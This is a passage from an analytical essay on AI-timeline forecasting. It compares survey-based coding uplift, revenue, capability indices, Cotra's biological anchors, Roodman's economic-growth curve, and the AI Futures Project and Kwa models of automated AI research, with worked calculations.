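| Current uplift of 4 | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |

The choice of target hardly affects this forecast, although it is a major problem for forecasts based on time horizons. The group's detailed model gives an uplift of 32 in the median case, and using that as the target adds less than four months to the forecast. The uncertainty comes instead from the starting level. Forecasts that start from METR's measured 1.04 and from the 4 reported by Anthropic's staff differ by two and a half years.

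The doubling time depends heavily on surveys of the same staff. The uplift they reported rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the last survey followed the arrival of Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months also reflects the opinions of two researchers who expect slower growth.

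Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The group replies that a constant bias would not affect the growth rate. That is correct if everyone overstates uplift minus 1 by the same factor, but enthusiasm could easily grow with each new model. The time it takes uplift to rise from 4 to 20 also depends on which quantity grows exponentially. The survey figures imply almost ten months if it is the reported uplift itself and five if it is uplift minus 1.

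METR has been consistently wary of such surveys. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. In the autumn, METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. With 12 as today's uplift and Kokotajlo's doubling time and target, the formula would give an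 automated coder in four months.

### Revenue

Revenue is harder to inflate than a survey answer because customers have to pay it. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI developer's annualized revenue grew tenfold for every 15-point gain on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The project extends that relationship to the revenue it guesses a company would have when it develops an automated coder.

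The weak premise is the guess about how much revenue corresponds to the milestone. If it is 100 times today's revenue, the milestone is two years away at tenfold growth a year, or 2.6 years away at sixfold growth, the middle of the group's median range. But a company that earns much of its revenue from chatbots or advertising might reach that level without replacing any programmers, while one that kept its best models for internal use might replace them all with much less revenue. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

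The growth rate of companies' combined revenue can rise even if no single company's growth rate does. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold.

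Suppose one company has 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other has 10% and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. A forecaster who fitted an accelerating curve to the total would predict growth far above tenfold, but the total's growth rate can never exceed that of the faster company. Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep up its growth rate now that it makes up so much of the total.

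### Capability indices

Epoch's index grows linearly, so the time to reach a given score is the number of points remaining divided by the points gained per year. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the best model at 161 points and growth at 15 points a year. No one has established what score an automated coder would need, let alone transformative AI, so the index alone is not enough to forecast when either will arrive.

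The index is more useful as a link between other measures. The AI Futures Project relates revenue to the index rather than directly to the date, so a slowdown in data-center construction or a speedup from automated research can affect the revenue forecast.

An index can miss abilities that matter. On Epoch's index, the best Chinese models were about four months behind the best American ones. The AI Futures Project noted that this gap would imply a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview by August 2026, which seemed false.

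A change in an index's growth rate also shifts forecasts for any target. In its November report on Anthropic, METR used the company's version of Epoch's index and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A level two years away at the old rate would be 13 months away at 1.9 times that rate, 16 months away at 1.5 times and under nine months away at 2.8 times.

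The size of this acceleration depends on which models the graph includes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, notes that public models alone could also show a one-time jump with Mythos, followed by progress at the former rate. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that interpretation hard to defend. A one-time jump would bring every future level forward by the same number of months, while a faster rate would bring distant levels forward by much more than near ones.

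METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look fast by comparison. Infobae also reports that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment more than METR would like.

### The trends against the six tests

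| Trend | Level that marks the milestone | Units and starting dates | Response to evidence | Earlier data | Other plausible inputs | New information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, constant doubling | Disputed by a factor of 80 | Any unit works, but the window matters | Strong | Good fit since 2019 | 1.7 to 7.3 years | Yes |
| Time horizon, *AI 2027* curve | Matters less as the curve steepens | Depends on the first doubling time | Weak for the level, strong for the doubling time | Hyperbola fitted worse than an exponential | 15 to 64 months to infinity | Little beyond the horizon data |
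| Coding uplift | 20 to 32 | Depends on subtracting 1 | Strong, but to self-reports | Seven months of surveys | 13 to 44 months | Yes, if the surveys are sound |
| Revenue | A guess | Depends on which companies | Strong | Several years of growth | 2 to 2.6 years for a hundredfold rise | Yes |
| Capability index | Unknown | Depends on which models | Strong | Steady until late 2025 | No date without a target | Overlaps with other benchmarks |

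None of the five arguments passes every test. The time horizon argument does best on measurement but badly on its target, and the uplift argument has the opposite strengths. That is a reason to use both if their errors are independent.

In August, Kokotajlo guessed the inputs for time horizons, uplift and revenue without working out the dates they implied. He was struck that all three methods then gave nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. But one person chose all the inputs, and the detailed model behind the three dates used the same projection of effective compute each time. The group admits its members may have leaned unconsciously toward what they already believed, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift numbers.

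The same question arises with the forecasts that followed METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when there will be a *superhuman AI researcher*, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Extending the trend in employees' reported productivity gave mid-2028, and extending the trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic says its AI systems handle gave late 2027. A straight-line projection of *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027.

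In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also wondered whether people should be so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's graph. The productivity and task-share trends rely on what Anthropic and its employees report about their own work, and the research-taste projection uses METR's estimate of the company's recent pace. If Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was less unusual than it looked, all of these dates could move later.

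## Arguments that borrow a number from biology or economic history

Extending a trend requires a target, and for most measures of AI nobody knows what the target should be. Some forecasters take one from biology. The human brain is the only system known to have general intelligence, so they estimate how much computation it performs and work out when AI developers will have enough to match it. Others extrapolate from the history of economic growth, without using measures of AI.

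### Moravec's estimate

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for around 2010. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a critique, retells his reasoning. Moravec started from the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best, and estimated that the whole brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. He then extrapolated the growth of computing power to predict that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010.

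In 2008, hardware reached the level Moravec had predicted, but nobody had human-level AI. He was wrong that a machine with that hardware would soon be as intelligent as a person.

A better estimate of the brain's computing power would not have helped much. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later estimated it at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure. Computers were becoming about a thousand times more powerful each decade, so Kurzweil's estimate would have moved Moravec's date only to 2021.

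### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec estimated the computation a brain performs each second, but modern AI systems also need an enormous amount of computation for training. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra therefore estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. She used six estimates, which she called *biological anchors*. Epoch AI's summary of the report describes them.

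The *lifetime anchor* is the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32. Those 32 years are about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second performs 10²⁴ over that time. Cotra's median for this anchor was much higher, about 10²⁸ operations with 2020 training methods.

Three anchors describe the training of a neural network about ten times as large as the brain, which uses 10¹⁶ operations for each second of experience. They differ in the *horizon*, which is how much experience the system needs before it can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. The formula is roughly

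training computation = operations per second × number of examples × seconds per example

With Cotra's figure of about 10¹³ examples, a one-second horizon requires 10²⁹ operations. An eight-hour horizon requires 3 × 10³³, and a one-year horizon requires 3 × 10³⁶.

The *genome anchor* assumes a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and its median was about 3 × 10³³. The *evolution anchor* adds up the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons, nearly all of which took place in nematodes. Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) gives 10⁴⁵ for Cotra's anchor, while Yudkowsky recalls about 10⁴³ from someone else's earlier calculation.

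Cotra gave the three neural-network anchors 65% of the weight and kept 10% for the possibility that all six were too low. According to *Biological Anchors*, an earlier essay by Alexander, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

To get these dates, she had to forecast how fast developers would approach each requirement. Their effective compute grows when they spend more, when a dollar buys more operations, and when better software needs fewer operations for the same result. The three yearly growth factors multiply, so

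waiting time = log(requirement / current effective compute) / log(yearly growth factor)

### One anchor with 2026 inputs

Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Alexander cites an Epoch figure of 3.6-fold yearly growth in training computation. At that rate, the largest training run would use about 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2026.

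Cotra stated her requirements in terms of 2020 software. Epoch estimates that software has become three times as efficient each year, which is 3⁶, or about 730, times over six years. The 10²⁷ operations are therefore equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ with 2020 software. An eight-hour horizon requires about 4,000 times as many. Effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year on Epoch's figures, so reaching that amount takes log(4,000) / log(10.7), or 3.5 years, which gives mid-2030.

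| Anchor | Operations with 2020 software | Growth stays at 10.7-fold a year | Growth slows to 3.6-fold after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, one-second horizon | 10²⁹ | Early 2026 | Early 2026 |
| Brain-sized network, eight-hour horizon | 3 × 10³³ | Mid-2030 | Mid-2033 |
| Brain-sized network, one-year horizon | 3 × 10³⁶ | Mid-2033 | Late 2038 |
| Evolution | 10⁴³ | Late 2039 | 2050 |

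The faster dates become less credible further down the table. To reach the evolution anchor by 2039, developers would have to use more than ten million times as much computation as in 2026, even if software keeps improving at the current rate.

A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by one year at the faster rate and 1.8 years at the slower one, which is why such uncertain numbers can give fairly similar dates. The similarity depends on the shared premise that an AI system becomes transformative once its developers can afford the requirement.

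Developers have already passed two of the anchors without producing transformative AI. Training Grok-3 took at least 100 times the 10²⁴ operations of a human lifetime, and the one-second horizon came within reach in early 2026. Alexander considers the one-second anchor ruled out, because AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds but are not AGI.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejects basing forecasts on any biological quantity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI arrives when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers clearly use energy in completely different ways. He thinks they also use computation in completely different ways, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because nobody knows the details.

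When AGI arrives depends on how much computing power exists, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first of these is easy to graph. Even a perfect forecast of available computing power would not settle the date, and Moravec's forecast did not settle it either.

One reply is that computation predicts AI progress better than power consumption does. AI systems have improved fairly predictably as developers used more computation, and few people would claim the same about power, except to the extent that more power allows more computation. That makes computation a useful measure of progress, but it doesn't show that the total amount the brain performs is the right target.

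Cotra did allow for growing knowledge by assuming that software improvements halve the required computation every two to three years. Yudkowsky tested this assumption on the period from 2006 to 2021, where it implied that better methods had made AI only about 50 times more efficient. Researchers using 2006 methods should then have been able to match any AI system of 2021 with 50 times its computation. He found this absurd, because nobody in 2006 knew how to train deep networks well, and extra computation would have achieved little.

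He was arguing about kinds of method, and he expected developers to reach AGI with one that a steady halving could not describe. But the test also suggested that a halving every two to three years was too slow.

### Karnofsky's bounding argument

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published shortly before Yudkowsky's essay, Karnofsky agrees with critics that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by brute-force training on year-long tasks, and that the method ignores factors sure to matter, such as the difficulty of collecting training data. He still uses the method to judge which probabilities are defensible.

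| By | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33–90% |

His argument for 2060 is that developers will by then be able to afford about the largest training runs anyone can imagine needing. They will have had 40 years to solve other problems, and if a cheaper method exists, they can use it. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then, which on most topics he would translate into a 60–65% probability that it had. He lowers this to 50% because of the burden of proof.

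Yudkowsky answers this kind of argument in his essay. The resources a method needs are an upper bound only if the method works, and he thought this one probably wouldn't. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. His imaginary opponent asks how Cotra's dates can be predictably too late if they aren't an upper bound. Yudkowsky concedes that the complaint has some merit, but replies that her method gives very little information about the date and that he has other reasons for expecting earlier dates.

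### When a bound is more reliable than the estimate

A bound based on a poor estimate can still be reliable if the forecaster leaves enough margin. Suppose the error in a requirement is normally distributed on a log scale, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The true requirement then has a 50% chance of being below the estimate and a 95% chance of being below 100,000 times the estimate. At 3.6-fold growth a year, that margin delays the forecast date by nine years.

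A margin doesn't help if the method fails at every scale. A 20% chance of that lowers the 95% to 76%, and no margin can raise it above 80%. Any probability beyond that has to come from other methods. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about this, and knowing the size of the brain doesn't resolve it.

The evolution anchor may be too low to serve as an upper bound, even though it looks like the safest one because evolution did produce intelligence. It counts only the computation done by animals' neurons. Rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the world the animals lived in, which could take far more computation.

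Bounds on how early transformative AI could arrive are much weaker. Engineers might need no more computation than evolution used, since they can plan and evolution can't, but we have no similar reason to think they need at least as much as a brain uses. Karnofsky's limit of 50% by 2036 therefore needs other support. One of his reasons was that developers would struggle to afford long-horizon training by then. With the 2026 inputs, they can afford a one-year horizon in mid-2033 if growth continues and in late 2038 if it slows. That reason is now much weaker, although the time needed to create suitable training data and environments could still justify a limit.

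Faster growth makes his minimum probabilities for 2060 and 2100 more likely to hold, since the computation will be available sooner than he assumed. Underestimating growth can therefore make a central estimate wrong without weakening a minimum probability for a late date. Overestimating growth would have weakened that minimum.

### What happened to Cotra's assumptions

In 2025, John Crox compared the inputs of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which builds on Cotra's work, with newer data from Epoch. *What Happened With Bio Anchors* also applies the comparison to Cotra. Both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computation, but neither accounted for developers training models for longer. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

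The forecast put the annual rise in software efficiency at about 30%, but it was 200%. On a log scale, this accounts for about three-quarters of the error, the gap between 3.6 and 10.7.

Cotra's main source was the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used, in which the required computation halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative task. She wrote that she had spent less time on software than on any other main part of the model. Later research found that software progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image benchmark was an easy one.

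She also limited the total improvement. For some anchors, she allowed software to cut the 2020 requirement by at most a factor of about 100 by 2100. At threefold progress a year, developers would reach that limit in just over four years.

Alexander describes the problem as crossing about twelve factors of ten. This takes 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold, so a forecaster starting in 2020 would get 2042 or 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042, partly because of the limit on software. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had criticized her for using single values instead of distributions for the price of computation and software progress. Distributions would have widened her range, but perhaps not enough. The fastest rate she quoted when explaining her estimate, a halving every 13 months, would have given 2037, so a range built only from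 the rates she quoted would still have left out the rate Epoch later measured.

Alexander concludes that correcting growth in computation and software is enough to bring the forecast to about 2030. This somewhat overstates the effect of those two corrections in Davidson's model. In Crox's calculation, faster growth moved the forecast for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from his estimate that late-2024 AI systems could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

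Yudkowsky suggested a less flattering explanation, that Cotra's parameters were uncertain enough to let her arrive at the 30-year wait forecasters tend to find reasonable. If so, a better software estimate would only have led her to adjust another parameter. She did use her judgment to slow the measured rate, which is compatible with this explanation, but she gave reasons and invited readers to choose their own values.

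The objection about methods has held up less well so far. Alexander sees no shift large enough to make Cotra's framework useless. The biggest change came in 2024, when developers began letting models use much more computation while answering a question, and he considers it too small to count. His judgment is debatable, because the change affected how much ability developers get from a given amount of training, and the anchors rely on that relationship.

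It is too early to know whether Cotra's date is right. Alexander calls it about 20 years too late, but he is comparing it with the current opinion of forecasters who expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey still gave 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. Cotra's input for software was wrong whether or not her date turns out to be right.

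### Extending economic history

The economist David Roodman used a different kind of evidence in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He fitted a curve to thousands of years of world output in which a larger economy grows faster. It is the source of the 2043–2065 range for explosive growth that Karnofsky cites. Roodman's model includes random shocks, but a version without them fits on one line:

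g = aYᴮ

Here g is the growth rate, Y is output, a is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is zero, growth stays constant. If B is positive, 1/g falls by B every year, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, like the hyperbola that METR tested. Starting from growth of 3% a year, the wait until 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, is

(1/0.03 − 1/0.30) / B = 30/B years

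The forecast depends on B, which can be estimated from two periods as log(ratio of growth rates) / log(ratio of outputs). Suppose, in round numbers, that world output has grown 300-fold since a time when it grew by 0.1% a year, and that it now grows by 3%. Then B is log(30) / log(300), or 0.60, and explosive growth is 50 years away, which is 2070 if we count from 2020. This is later than Roodman's range because his curve fits the whole of history and does not have to match today's growth rate.

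Now suppose the forecaster looks only at rich countries since about 1870. Their output per person has grown by roughly 2% a year throughout and is now about 20 times as high as it was then. The ratio of growth rates is 1, so its logarithm is zero and B is zero too, which implies that explosive growth never comes.

The two estimates use the same formula, but the long period includes the change from almost no growth to modern growth, while the short period begins after most of that change. No statistical test can determine which period is relevant to AI. That depends on why growth accelerated and why it then stopped accelerating.

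### Why growth sped up and then levelled off

People who favor the long period explain both with a feedback loop. For most of history, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. The loop ended when people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company can use its revenue to buy computers and run more AI workers much faster than a population can grow.

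Steady economic growth has been accompanied by growing research effort. In Davidson's data, the US research workforce grew by 4.3% a year. If that increase was needed just to keep economic growth at about 2%, extending the 2% trend assumes that the workforce can keep growing as fast. With a stable population and no AI researchers, economic growth might slow down.

Critics reply that the early data are too poor to establish a smooth acceleration. If growth in the early period was 0.3% a year instead of 0.1%, B falls to 0.40 and the date moves from 2070 to 2094. The data may also show a few long eras of steady growth separated by jumps, such as the one from farming to industry. In that case, another jump could happen at any time, and the curve would not help predict when.

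The curve has also been inaccurate since the 19th century. With B at 0.60, an economy growing by 2% a year in 1870 would have reached infinite output by 1953. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population that reaches infinity on November 13, 2026. Population growth has instead been slowing since around 1970.

Defenders can say that the loop broke, but then the argument establishes less. If growth will accelerate again only once AI can replace human workers, we can't use past growth to predict when such AI will arrive. Past growth still supports the weaker claim that very fast growth would not be unprecedented in kind. Davidson's separate report on explosive growth, which economists reviewed, reached a similar conclusion. Karnofsky quotes Davidson as finding no good economic reason to dismiss transformative AI this century, and uses Roodman's projection,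 like the base rate, to judge the burden of proof.

### The two arguments against the six tests

| Test | Training a brain-sized network | Long-run economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| From the number to the date | Assumes that enough computation will produce transformative AI | Dates fast growth, but not the AI that would cause it |
| Units and start dates | Counting watts instead of operations gives a different answer | The starting year can change 2070 to never |
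| Response to evidence | Strong for spending and software, weak for what AI systems can do | A few years of new data hardly change a fit to thousands |
| Earlier data | Moravec's version failed, and Cotra's software rate was far too low | Poor fit since the 19th century |
| Other plausible inputs | 2030 to 2038 for horizons from a day to a year | 2070, 2094 or never |
| New information | The size of the requirement | Whether very fast growth has a precedent |

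A forecaster whose prior comes from Davidson's computation version has already counted the growth of computation, and would count it again by using the anchors. The anchors add only an estimate of how much computation transformative AI requires. If developers had already passed every anchor except evolution and AI were still far from transformative, she should lower her probability that computation was the main obstacle, even though the formula would imply that little time remained.

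A forecaster can also count economic history twice. If she lowers her prior because growth has been steady since 1870, and then adds Roodman's curve as a separate argument for early dates, she uses those years again, because they are also the last part of his data. She would do better to estimate how likely the old feedback loop is to return, and make one adjustment for the whole record.

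## A simple and a detailed model of the same process

The arguments so far mostly take the speed of AI research as given. But AI systems now do part of that research, and the more of it they do, the faster it may go. The AI Futures Project has built a detailed simulation of this feedback. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, then simplified it into a much smaller model. Comparing the two indicates how much the forecast date depends on the simulation's extra detail.

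### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a simulation that, by Kwa's count, has 33 parameters. It starts from METR's time-horizon trend but allows for a slowdown in computing power and for the help AI gives to its own development. Kwa talked to the authors and summarized their equations in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Somewhat simplified, the simulation repeats seven steps:

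1. It multiplies training computation C by software efficiency S to get effective compute, E = C × S.
2. A logistic (S-shaped) curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at that level of E. To position the curve, the authors extend the time-horizon trend until it reaches the horizon they think an automated coder needs.
3. It divides human programmers and AI systems among the tasks and combines their work into total coding labor.
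4. It takes roughly the square root of that total, because four times as many programmers working in parallel get only about twice as much done.
5. It combines this labor with the computing power available for experiments, which gives the rate at which the company runs experiments.
6. It multiplies that rate by the researchers' average research taste. A one-in-a-thousand human researcher has 3.7 times the taste of the median one, and AI systems replace the human researchers they surpass.
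7. The product is research effort R, which improves software at the rate dS/dt = R × S^(1−β).

Better software raises E, and the cycle starts again. Software efficiency S grows at a yearly rate of R/S^β, where R is research effort and β measures how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better. With β at 0.65, research effort has to rise by 57% each time efficiency doubles to keep the growth rate steady.

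The third step assumes that tasks can substitute for one another only slightly. Suppose AI does half the coding tasks instantly and all the programmers move to the other half. If no task could substitute for another, output would double. With the model's default setting, it rises 2.8-fold, because a company can get a little more value by doing more of the automated tasks.

The simulation continues past the automated coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and then to superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This later period, called *takeoff*, is fastest when AI systems' research taste improves more quickly than new ideas become harder to find. With Eli Lifland's inputs, the simulation gave a 38% chance of that.

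With Lifland's inputs, the median date for the automated coder was late 2030. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. The group's previous model had put a similar milestone, the superhuman coder, in 2027 or 2028, while the new one gave 2032. Most of that change came from better equations for how AI speeds up research, and less of it came from new evidence.

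### Kwa's eight parameters

Kwa praised the work but found the number of parameters overwhelming, since he had to trust whoever had estimated them. He also disliked how much depended on time horizons. Nobody had established what a three-year horizon would mean in practice or how horizons relate to the speed of research. Changing one parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon gets, could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

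In February 2026 he spent about 15 hours on a smaller model and described it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀ / (C × S))^v)

The first gives the growth of software efficiency, and the second gives f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. E₅₀ is the effective compute at which that share reaches 50%. The table explains the other symbols and lists Kwa's eight assumptions.

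| Quantity | Meaning | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| S | Software efficiency | Growing fivefold a year in January 2026 |
| C | Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |
| L | Human researchers | Double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| f | Share of tasks automated | 25–50% in January 2026 |
| 1/v | How slowly automation rises with effective compute | 1.5 to 4.2 |
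| α / (α + ζ) | Labor's share of the contribution to research | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| α + ζ | Combined returns to labor and computing power | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | How much harder software becomes to improve | 0.3 to 1 |

The term L/(1 − f) means that people work only on the tasks AI can't do, and that the automated tasks never delay them. At 50% automation, each remaining task gets twice as much human labor, and at 99% it gets 100 times as much. The equation then multiplies labor by computing power, each raised to an exponent below 1. Economists call this a *Cobb-Douglas* function.

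Kwa chose three assumptions to make the model cautious: tasks can't replace one another at all, AI never quite reaches 100% of the work, and time horizons don't grow faster than exponentially. Kwa's choice of a Cobb-Douglas function, however, brings the date slightly forward, because in the larger model a shortage of labor eventually limits what extra computing power can achieve.

He ran the model many times with inputs drawn from these ranges. The median date for automating more than 99% of AI research was in 2032 (late 2032 in his introduction, mid-2032 in his list of results). In most runs, research output rose 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035.

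Kwa also fixed one parameter at a time and let the others vary. Only β and 1/v changed the median much. Even with β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median was 2034. To move the median to 2036 by changing 1/v alone, he had to raise 1/v to 3.6. At that value, effective compute must grow 37-fold to take automation from 50% to 73%.

### The same forecast by hand

The second equation becomes easier to use when written in odds:

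f / (1 − f) = (effective compute / E₅₀)^v

Take the middle of Kwa's ranges for f and 1/v, which are 37.5% and 2.85. The odds of automation then start at 0.6 (0.375/0.625) and have to reach 99 (0.99/0.01), which is a 165-fold increase. Effective compute must therefore grow by a factor of 165^2.85, or about 2.1 million. If software improves fivefold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold, so the wait is

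log(2,100,000) / log(13) = 5.7 years

Counting from January 2026, that gives September 2031. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Wait in years | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | September 2031 |
| 1/v of 1.5 | 3.0 | End of 2028 |
| 1/v of 4.2 | 8.4 | May 2034 |
| 50% automated in January 2026 | 5.1 | February 2031 |
| 25% automated in January 2026 | 6.3 | Spring 2032 |
| Target of 90% | 3.0 | Start of 2029 |
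| Target of 99.9% | 8.2 | March 2034 |

Raising the target from 90% to 99.9% automation moves the date more than five years later. The model never reaches full automation, so a forecaster has to decide what share is enough, much as she has to choose a time horizon for the automated coder.

This calculation leaves out the first equation, so in it automation doesn't speed up research, software doesn't become harder to improve, and growth in computing power and the workforce doesn't slow after 2029. Yet the date it gives is only about a year earlier than Kwa's median.

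One reason is that the omissions partly cancel out. Working through both equations in half-year steps, with every parameter in the middle of its range, gives a date between mid-2032 and early 2033, depending on when in 2029 growth slows. Without the feedback from automation, the date would be about nine months later. The slowdown and the rising difficulty of research together delay it by about two years. By 2032, software efficiency is growing less than threefold a year, even though AI is doing most of the research.

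The other reason is that adding labor raises research output only modestly in this model. Going from 37.5% to 99% automation multiplies the labor on each remaining task by 62.5, but because α is 0.21, research output rises only 2.4-fold. Three years of growth in computing power raise it about sevenfold. Since the modeler supplies that growth as an input, most of the forecast is already a trend extrapolation.

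The hand calculation is less accurate for late dates. With 1/v at 3.6, it gives early 2033, while Kwa's simulation gives 2036. The simulation's date is later because slow automation continues into the slowdown after 2029, when each further step takes longer. A forecaster who only wants a median could use the hand calculation, but she would underestimate the chance of a long wait.

### What the smaller model gives up

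Kwa's model does not include research taste as a separate skill, which the larger model represents with about six parameters. He thinks early research taste is continuous with the planning that coding requires, and he ignores its later forms. His model can therefore help forecast when AI takes over AI research, but not how fast takeoff would be.

Kwa's model can't estimate how soon superintelligence would follow the automated coder, which is a serious loss for anyone whose main concern is what happens next. In the December version with Lifland's inputs, superintelligence followed within a year in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%. Lifland raised the three-year figure to 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model doesn't cover the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Neither model represents how AI's effects on the wider economy would feed back into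 AI progress.

A reader can check Kwa's model, whereas even Kwa needed a meeting with the authors to understand the original. While experimenting with the original model's website, he was puzzled to find that changing the growth of time horizons also changed the length of takeoff, from 2.7 years to more than four. He had read that horizons mattered only up to the automated coder. Someone in the discussion tested an explanation by delaying the automated coder to about 2040 in two different ways, and takeoff lasted four years and two months both times. A later takeoff is slower mainly because computing power is growing more slowly by then. In Kwa's model, a reader can find the growth of computing power in one line.

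Assumptions are also easier to miss in a large model. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that it had been treating the current pace of progress as if humans alone produced it. This simplified the calculation and was harmless while AI contributed little, but as AI's contribution grew, it would have made the forecast dates too early. The group also hadn't allowed for the time it takes to train a new model before a software improvement takes effect, and correcting that made very fast takeoffs less likely.

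The larger model responds to more kinds of evidence. Between December and April, Lifland's median forecast for the automated coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because of new time-horizon measurements. Kwa's equations don't use those measurements. His forecast changes when someone revises the estimate of how much research AI can do or how fast that share rises, and nobody measures either well.

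### Is the sensitivity a fault?

Kwa presented the range from 2028 to 2049 as a defect of the larger model. A commenter replied that a model should be uncertain if reality is, and that precise models tend to make people overconfident. Kwa answered that much of this uncertainty comes from the poorly understood link between time horizons and automation. Researchers could skip that link by measuring uplift directly, for research as a whole and not only for coding.

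One of the larger model's authors doubted that this would give much narrower ranges, because there was so little evidence about uplift or its trend. He also thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall views were more uncertain than the model's forecast. They eventually agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better basis for forecasts by the end of 2026, though they may have disagreed about how likely this was.

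In the same exchange, Kwa argued that even rough guesses about uplift count against dates as late as 2049. Suppose AI could do at most 20% of AI research at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later. The odds of automation would then have risen 2.4-fold, from 0.25 to 0.6. At that rate they would reach 99, or 99% automation, in another 5.8 years, in late 2031. This estimate uses no figures for computing power or software, but it is close to the result of the first hand calculation.

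But the 37.5% came from an uplift of 1.6 on the larger model's website, and the author explained that the figure should have been 1.8, which corresponds to 44% automation. With that correction, the odds rose 3.2-fold in 2025, and the date moves 20 months earlier, to early 2030, because a trend drawn through two guesses is very sensitive to each of them.

Two weeks after Kwa's note, METR (2026) reported that uplift is difficult to measure. Its first experiment, on data from early 2025, had found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. A second experiment began in August 2025, but so many developers refused to work without AI that METR considered its estimate of uplift unreliable and probably too low.

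### Estimating uplift from code

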